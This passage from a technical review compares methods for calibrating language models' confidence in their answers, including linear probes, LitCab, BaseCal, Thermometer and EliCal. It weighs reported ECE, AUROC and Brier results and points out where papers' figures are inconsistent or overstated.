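Stated confidence did far worse on CaT than the token probabilities it was meant to improve on. Liu and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 7B can't follow the request to state its confidence because it hasn't been instruction-tuned. That may be part of the reason, but instruction tuning doesn't solve the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.513 on MMLU when the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was asked for a percentage in the usual chat format. P(True), which uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True", had an ECE of 0.233.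 The figures were 0.214 and 0.074 for the 70-billion-parameter version without the chat format, but the improvement can't be attributed to size or format alone because both changed. The paper proposes presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, which in some cases made calibration better than the base model's.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence with how reliably a model can answer a question, rather than with whether a particular answer is right. On TriviaQA, Olmo 3 7B Instruct's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.322, worse than the 0.251 obtained with random numbers. After isotonic regression, stated confidence was competitive with a linear probe. This suggests that the poor ECE of stated confidence on CaT is largely a problem of scale, which can be corrected using marked answers. The low acc@50 is harder to fix because it reflects how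 the answers are ranked by confidence.

### A linear probe on the same benchmark

If the hidden state contains the useful signal, a calibrator may not need to pass it through tens of thousands of logits. Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, tested the ActCab probe on the same five short-answer tasks with Llama 2 7B. ActCab averages the last layer's hidden states over the answer and passes the result through a logistic function, so it has only 4,097 parameters, compared with LitCab's 131 million. It learns from four sampled answers per question, each marked right or wrong, so its training data reflect the model's accuracy.

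ActCab's average ECE was 0.054, lower than LitCab's 0.089 and slightly lower than that of fine-tuned HADEMIF. Its average Brier score was 0.172, compared with 0.199 for LitCab, 0.182 for frozen HADEMIF and 0.178 for fine-tuned HADEMIF. ActCab's soft targets account for part of its gain in ECE. With right-or-wrong targets, the probe had an ECE of 0.080 and a Brier score of 0.177, still better than LitCab on both. HADEMIF appeared at a conference the following year, but Zhou and colleagues didn't include ActCab among their baselines.

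These averages somewhat overstate ActCab's advantage. Its Brier score on WikiQA is 0.104, half that of LitCab and HADEMIF, probably because it was scored on a different set of answers. In another test in the same paper, with fewer examples in the prompt, the most confident of four sampled answers to each WikiQA question was right only 11% of the time. Giving every answer a confidence equal to that accuracy would produce a Brier score of 0.099. The LitCab figures are identical to those in the original LitCab paper, so they were probably computed on other, more accurate answers. Without WikiQA, ActCab still has a lower ECE than frozen HADEMIF (0.056 against 0.071) but a higher Brier score (0.189 against 0.175). Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang also report neither acc@50 nor coverage, so the comparison provides little evidence about filtering.

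The ActCab paper also tests whether a confidence signal can improve the answers, which the HADEMIF paper does not. Its decoding method, CoDec, considers the seven most probable tokens at each step and picks the one with the highest weighted sum of its probability (weight 0.3) and its ActCab confidence (weight 0.7). CoDec keeps the resulting answer only if ActCab gives it, as a whole, higher confidence than it gives the model's ordinary answer. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 32.8% to 35.0%, fell slightly on SciQ, and stayed the same on WikiQA. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers, which includes refusals, rose from 30% to 47%.

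In one case, the model answered with the ordinary method that Einstein failed mathematics and physics at school, but with CoDec it answered that there was no evidence he had failed any subject. Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang suggest that CoDec works when the correct fact was in the model's training data but the model gives a popular misconception a higher probability, and that it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. The same limit probably applies to HADEMIF's changes to the logits.

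### A test of LitCab on newer models

In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) tested LitCab on four newer models as a baseline for their method, CCPS. They trained each calibrator on a mixture of question sets and tested it on MMLU. This is a harder test than CaT's, where training and test questions come from the same dataset.

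CCPS assumes that a confident answer should be hard to change. For each token of the answer, it pushes the last hidden state in five steps in the direction that lowers the token's probability fastest. It records 75 features, such as how large a push makes another token the most likely. A small network, trained on answers marked correct or incorrect, converts these features into a confidence score.

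The table gives the results for MMLU questions without answer options. The models answered in up to 30 tokens, and GPT-4o mini marked the answers.

| Model | ECE, LitCab | ECE, calibration-tuning | ECE, CCPS | AUROC, LitCab | AUROC, calibration-tuning | AUROC, CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.088 | 0.088 | 0.080 | 0.660 | 0.709 | 0.693 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.344 | 0.094 | 0.067 | 0.625 | 0.693 | 0.666 |
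| Mistral Small 24B | 0.112 | 0.108 | 0.068 | 0.664 | 0.682 | 0.714 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.284 | 0.229 | 0.087 | 0.623 | 0.563 | 0.664 |

LitCab's ECE on Llama 3.1 8B is about the same as its short-answer average on CaT, but on the two Qwen models it is three to four times as high. LitCab ranks answers worse than CCPS on all four models, by at most 0.05 AUROC. The pattern is similar on multiple-choice questions, where LitCab's ECE reaches 0.497 for Qwen 2.5 14B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

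Two of the multiple-choice results that Khanmohammadi and colleagues report for LitCab are inconsistent. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the ECE for the same confidences. On ordinary MMLU, they report an ECE of 0.456 and a Brier score of 0.200 for Qwen 2.5 14B, but 0.456 squared is 0.208. For Qwen 2.5 32B, they report 0.432 and 0.159, but 0.432 squared is 0.187. In each pair, either one figure is wrong or the two were computed from different confidences. The figures for questions without options pass this check.

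The training settings may explain some of LitCab's poor results. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained every method for 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. On CaT's phrase tasks, Liu and colleagues used a tenth of that rate and could have taken at most about 650 steps. LitCab's loss keeps pushing confidences towards 0 and 1, so training for much longer at a higher rate could easily make it overconfident. This doesn't explain why LitCab worked well on Llama and Mistral with the same training settings. The comparison also leaves out uncalibrated sequence confidence, so it is unclear whether LitCab made the Qwen models' calibration worse or only failed to improve it. Repeating the original training exactly takes some guesswork, because *Code and benchmark for LitCab* gives commands for evaluating a language model on the datasets but none for training LitCab.

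Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite HADEMIF but didn't test it, so its CaT scores still rest on Zhou and colleagues' own experiments.

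## Calibrating for new questions, with few labels or without the weights

The same raw signal can correspond to a very different accuracy on new questions than on the calibration set, and the calibrator's output will not reveal the change. Refitting the calibrator can correct this, but it requires newly labeled answers and, for many methods, access to the model's internals, and engineers often lack one or both.

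### A change in the share of right answers

Suppose an engineer fits a calibrator on 1,000 answers, 700 of them right. It has only two outputs, 0.9 and 0.5, and both are perfectly calibrated on those answers. The engineer then applies it to 1,000 harder questions, of which the model gets 200 right. Assume that, as before, the calibrator gives 0.9 to 64% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones.

| Confidence | Old questions, right / wrong | Accuracy | New questions, right / wrong | Accuracy |
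|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 450 / 50 | 0.90 | 129 / 133 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 250 / 250 | 0.50 | 71 / 667 | 0.10 |

Confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones equally well on both sets, with an AUROC of 0.74, because AUROC depends only on how confidence is distributed within each group. However, the probabilities are far too high on the new questions. Average confidence is 0.60 and accuracy is 0.20, so the ECE is about 0.40.

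Bayes' rule gives the correction. If s is the raw signal and π is the share of answers that are right, a calibrated confidence c satisfies

$$\log\frac{c}{1-c}=\log\frac{P(s\mid \text{right})}{P(s\mid \text{wrong})}+\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Only the last term has changed, from log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Subtracting the difference, 2.23, from every log-odds turns 0.9 into 0.49 and 0.5 into 0.10, which are the accuracies in the table. In Platt scaling, this means changing the shift (or intercept) b and keeping the slope a. Temperature scaling of a finished confidence has no shift to change, as *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out. The temperatures that Si and colleagues fitted on Natural Questions likewise left larger errors on question sets where their system was right less often.

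An engineer who doesn't know π for the new questions can estimate the intercept from a few marked answers. The best-fitting intercept makes the average corrected confidence equal the share of right answers in the sample. With 50 marked answers, its standard error in this example is about 0.39. An error of that size would change the corrected confidence of 0.49 to roughly 0.40 or 0.59, and that of 0.10 to 0.07 or 0.14. Reporting these values is still much better than reporting the uncorrected 0.9 and 0.5.

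Fifty answers can be too few if the model is nearly always wrong. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state a confidence before and after reasoning, reports accuracy of about 5% on SimpleQA. At that rate, a sample of 50 has an 8% chance of containing no right answers. The fitted intercept would then fall without limit and push every confidence to zero. A mild penalty for moving the intercept away from its old value prevents this.

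### When a new intercept is not enough

The example assumes label shift, meaning the share of right answers changes but the distribution of confidence within right answers and within wrong answers stays the same. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibrating language model judges, tests this assumption separately from covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but the model is as accurate as before on each kind. An engineer can then reweight the old marked answers to match the new mix, without marking new ones, provided the old questions include every kind in the new set.

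Both assumptions can fail. If the new questions invite popular misconceptions, answers with high confidence may no longer be more likely to be correct. Suppose half the new answers have a confidence of 0.9, the other half have 0.5, and 20% of each half are correct. Refitting only the intercept changes these confidences to 0.34 and 0.06, although both should be 0.20. Refitting the slope as well would bring both to 0.20, but the confidence would no longer help anyone choose between answers.

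A full refit can work with about 100 labels if the confidence scores still rank right answers above wrong ones fairly well. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to read a question and another model's answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. On answers from four open models that were not represented in its training data, its ranking was still fairly good, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its ECE was 0.259. Platt scaling on 100 labelled answers lowered the ECE to 0.076, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.058, averaged over 25 random samples of 100. They recommend refitting when only the scale is off, and fine-tuning when the ranking has also got worse.

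Unmarked questions can also help. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes PAIC, a calibrator that learns from 500 marked answers to old questions and 500 new prompts without answers. In all six comparisons, it had a lower average loss than Platt scaling and the other curves fitted only to old answers. In one of them, the number of new prompts made almost no difference (0.166 with 100, 0.167 with 500 and 0.166 with 1,000). A more flexible calibrator, which fits separate curves to groups of questions, did worse than PAIC every time, and worse than no calibration when Qwen moved to a new task.

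### Thermometer: a temperature from unlabelled questions

Thermometer also uses unmarked questions, to predict the temperature that a new task needs. A small network reads the language model's last hidden state for each prompt and outputs a temperature. The temperature for the whole task is the average over its N prompts:

$$T_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi(h_n)$$

The network ψ learns from other tasks with known answers. In each training step it uses a batch of prompts from one task to predict a temperature, and the log loss on their answers measures how good that temperature is. A weak penalty discourages temperatures far from 1. On a new task the method needs only the prompts, and it makes the language model about 0.5% slower.

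*Thermometer* tests the method on Llama 2 7B Chat. For MMLU, the network trains on 56 of the 57 subjects and predicts a temperature for the remaining one, and this is repeated for each subject. MRQA is a collection of question sets with free-text answers, and the paper keeps six of these sets for testing. The table gives average ECE.

| Test | Uncalibrated | One temperature from other tasks | Thermometer | Temperature from the task's own labels |
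|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| MRQA | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 |

On MMLU, Thermometer closes most of the gap between a borrowed temperature and one fitted on the task. On free-text answers, its advantage over the borrowed temperature is only 0.006, which is within the margin of error. The ECE in the free-text test also measures something slightly different, the calibration of the probability the model gives to its "Yes" or "No" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The labels depend on a similarity score such as ROUGE-L, which often marks correct answers wrong.

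On MMLU, ordinary temperature scaling matched Thermometer once it had about thirty labelled questions from the new subject. Thermometer is therefore most useful when labelling even thirty questions is impractical, for instance because the tasks change constantly. A network trained on the 7B model also improved calibration for the 13B and 70B versions.

Thermometer does little to help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, because it predicts a single temperature for each task. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested it as a baseline with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*. On five question sets that the calibrators had not trained on, its ECE averaged 0.07, but its AUROC was 0.639, below the 0.686 of the model's own sequence confidence. Most of the temperatures from Thermometer and a similar method were between 5 and 10. Ni and colleagues explain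 that temperatures this high lower confidence on all questions, so confidence ends up near the average accuracy.

### BaseCal: borrowing the base model's calibration

Tan and colleagues propose two versions of BaseCal, which needs no correctness labels, not even from other tasks. The method relies on the finding that post-training tends to damage the base model's good calibration.

BaseCal-ReEval takes the post-trained model's answer and uses the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. This requires keeping a second model in memory and running it once over every answer.

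BaseCal-Proj avoids the second model. During training, both models read the same questions and answers, and a linear layer learns to turn the post-trained model's last hidden state into the base model's:

$$\hat h_{\text{base}}=Wh_{\text{post}}+b$$

The base model's output layer then converts the result into token probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix W has about 17 million entries. Training used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset, without their reference answers. The post-trained model writes its answers as before.

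Tan and colleagues report that ReEval cuts ECE by an average of 42.90% compared with "the best unsupervised baselines". They tested it in 15 settings (three models on five question sets), and the 42.90% is the drop from the average ECE of stated confidence alone (0.287) to ReEval's average (0.164). Stated confidence has the lowest average ECE among the baselines that ran in every setting, but it often isn't the best in individual settings. The second row below, calculated from the paper's results, uses the lowest baseline ECE in each setting.

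| Method | All 15 settings | TriviaQA | Natural Questions, WebQuestions, SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.287 | 0.224 | 0.343 | 0.184 |
| Best baseline in each setting | 0.234 | 0.192 | 0.306 | 0.058 |
| BaseCal-Proj | 0.186 | 0.070 | 0.267 | 0.058 |
| BaseCal-ReEval | 0.164 | 0.057 | 0.241 | 0.041 |
| Temperature scaling with labels | 0.087 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.143 |

BaseCal cuts calibration error by about 30% compared with the best baseline in each case. This comparison is harsh because nobody knows in advance which baseline will do best, so the fair figure is probably between 30% and 43%. The variation across question sets matters more. BaseCal is well calibrated on TriviaQA and MMLU, but it is still off by about a quarter on the other three sets, because the base models are overconfident there too. Temperature scaling with labels has a third of that error.

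Tan and colleagues answer that a temperature fitted on one question set fails on another. Averaged over pairs of free-text sets for Llama, the ECE of temperature scaling rose by 0.089 on new questions, while that of BaseCal-Proj stayed the same. But temperature scaling averaged only 0.063 on the same four sets with matching labels, so it would be at roughly 0.15 with labels from a different set, still below BaseCal-Proj's average of 0.20. For Llama, then, using labels from a different set seems to have been better than using none.

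The paper also shows that, at any fixed threshold, the answers that pass with BaseCal-Proj are more accurate than those that pass with the original confidence. This is weak evidence of better filtering, because fewer answers pass when confidences are lower. Comparing accuracy at equal coverage would show whether BaseCal-Proj filters better. BaseCal did better with larger models, and ReEval's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.112 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 0.044 for the 72B version. Tan and colleagues didn't test reasoning models.

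### Self-consistency first, then a thousand labels

Ni and colleagues propose EliCal, which needs few correctness labels. They argue that a model must learn to express confidence before anyone can calibrate that confidence, and that the first step doesn't require knowing the right answers.

The study used 567,647 questions from five factual question sets. In the first stage, the model writes one answer by picking the most probable token at each step, then 20 more by sampling. LoRA matrices and a linear layer, which reads the last token of the question, learn to predict the share of the 20 sampled answers that agree with the first answer. In the second stage, the LoRA matrices and linear layer are trained further on 1,000 questions with known answers, this time to predict the share of sampled answers that are right. The model's original weights stay frozen.

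The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, averaged over test questions from the five training sets and from five other factual sets.

| Method | Questions with known answers | AUROC, training sets | AUROC, other sets | ECE, training sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, 20 samples | 0 | 0.736 | 0.702 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| First stage only | 0 | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
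| Second stage only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| EliCal, both stages | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Either stage alone is mediocre, but the two together are much better. With all 567,647 questions labelled, the second stage alone has an AUROC of 0.862 on the training sets, so Ni and colleagues say that EliCal reaches about 98% of the best result with 0.18% of the labels. Comparing gains over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) is fairer, and by that measure EliCal reaches 95%, which is still impressive.

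The gain depends on the model. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, EliCal had an AUROC of 0.795 on test questions from the training sets, against 0.774 for plain self-consistency. The main benefit for this model is speed, since EliCal needs one pass through the question, while self-consistency needs 20 generated answers. Ni and colleagues also used those test questions to choose when to stop training, which probably inflates the scores on them for every trained method, so the scores on the other five sets are more reliable.

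EliCal also takes more work than "a thousand labels" suggests. Each labelled question needs a reference answer and a mark for every sampled response, although a language model can do the marking. The first stage used over 11 million sampled answers, but EliCal did just as well with only two per question. Like P(IK), EliCal gives every answer to a question the same confidence.

Agreement can also replace labels for reasoning models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits a calibrator to agreement between samples and tests it on languages not used for fitting. The calibrator's ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. A variant that starts from token probabilities did well on familiar questions but did worse than the main version under every kind of shift. The paper suggests that the relation between token probability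 and agreement changes from one dataset to another.

### What each method needs to see

An engineer can use these methods only with access to the signals they need. The table sorts the main calibrators by the minimum access each requires.

| Access | Signals | Calibrators |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | stated confidence, agreement between samples, wording | Platt scaling or isotonic regression on these signals, a separate model such as Pinocchio |
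| Token probabilities | sequence confidence, P(True), margins, entropy | the same curves, decision trees, temperature scaling |
| Hidden states and output layer | last or middle hidden states | probes, LitCab, HADEMIF, Thermometer, BaseCal-Proj |
| Trainable weights | the whole network | calibration-tuning, EliCal |

BaseCal-ReEval needs only the answer text from the post-trained model, but it also needs token probabilities from the matching base model, which companies that sell closed models rarely release.

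Hayes and colleagues write that many commercial models, including GPT models, don't return token probabilities, and that this is increasingly common among newer models. GPT-4.1 is one exception, since Goldshtein and colleagues could use the probabilities of its top tokens. Access can differ between two models from the same company, so an engineer should read the documentation for the exact model before choosing a calibrator. A calibrator that needs only text will still work after a change of supplier, though its curve will need refitting.

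### Calibration from text alone

When only the model's text output is available, the options are to ask the model for its confidence or to sample its answers repeatedly. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that sampling takes more compute. The difference is largest for reasoning models, since each additional sample includes another chain of thought.

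If an answer doesn't state its confidence as a number, a program can estimate it from the wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) models how confident different readers would judge an answer to be and applies Platt scaling to the average of those judgments. In that paper, Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling, isotonic regression or a lookup table.

The same preference appears for stated confidences, for the reason shown in the base-rate example. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted several calibrators on half of each model's stated confidences and tested them on the other half. PopQA is a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The figures are ECE values.

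| Model and questions | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Natural Questions | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, Natural Questions | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 |

Temperature scaling can't lower a stated confidence of 0.9 below 0.5. If about 20% of the answers are right, a calibration error of at least about 0.3 remains, which is close to what the table shows.

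The Brier score captures more than ECE. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* asks each model how likely it is to answer a question correctly and compares that estimate with the share of 100 sampled answers that are right. The table gives the mean squared difference between the two, before and after isotonic regression, alongside the result for a linear probe. The model gpt-oss-20b is an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI.

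| Model and questions | Stated | Stated, isotonic | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.116 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.110 |
| gpt-oss-20b, SimpleQA Verified | 0.189 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B, SimpleQA Verified | 0.467 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, SimpleQA Verified | 0.274 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

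On TriviaQA, recalibrated text confidence does better than the probe for gpt-oss-20b and clearly worse for the other two models. Olmo's recalibrated confidence looked competitive with a probe by ECE, but here its error is two thirds higher than the probe's. Low scores on SimpleQA Verified are easy to achieve, because a model that gets 5% of answers right would score at most 0.048 by reporting 0.05 for every question.

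Whether sampling ranks answers better than asking the model for its confidence also depends on the model. In Ni and colleagues' test of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, agreement among 20 samples had an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues found the reverse for two newer models in a much smaller test, perhaps because newer models are better at stating a confidence. Agreement also ranks answers poorly on some factual questions. Its AUROC for Qwen was only 0.554 on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

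Hayes and colleagues provide the broadest test of recent commercial models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, with 1,953 responses to questions from 20 benchmarks. Only some of the questions are factual, and many involve images or mathematics. Platt scaling lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034. AUROC stayed at 0.610 because Platt scaling doesn't change how answers are ranked. The Brier score after scaling was 0.232, while always reporting the average accuracy would score 0.25 at worst. On these questions, scaling can make stated confidence match accuracy on average, but it remains a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

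Pinocchio itself had an AUROC of 0.863 and a Brier score of 0.164 on the same responses, although its ECE of 0.107 was worse than that of the rescaled stated confidence. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it was trained on 32,419 labelled responses from seven models. Its input also includes the names of the benchmark and the model. Without them its AUROC fell to 0.813, perhaps because a benchmark's name indicates how often models answer its questions correctly. Questions from ordinary users don't come with a benchmark name.
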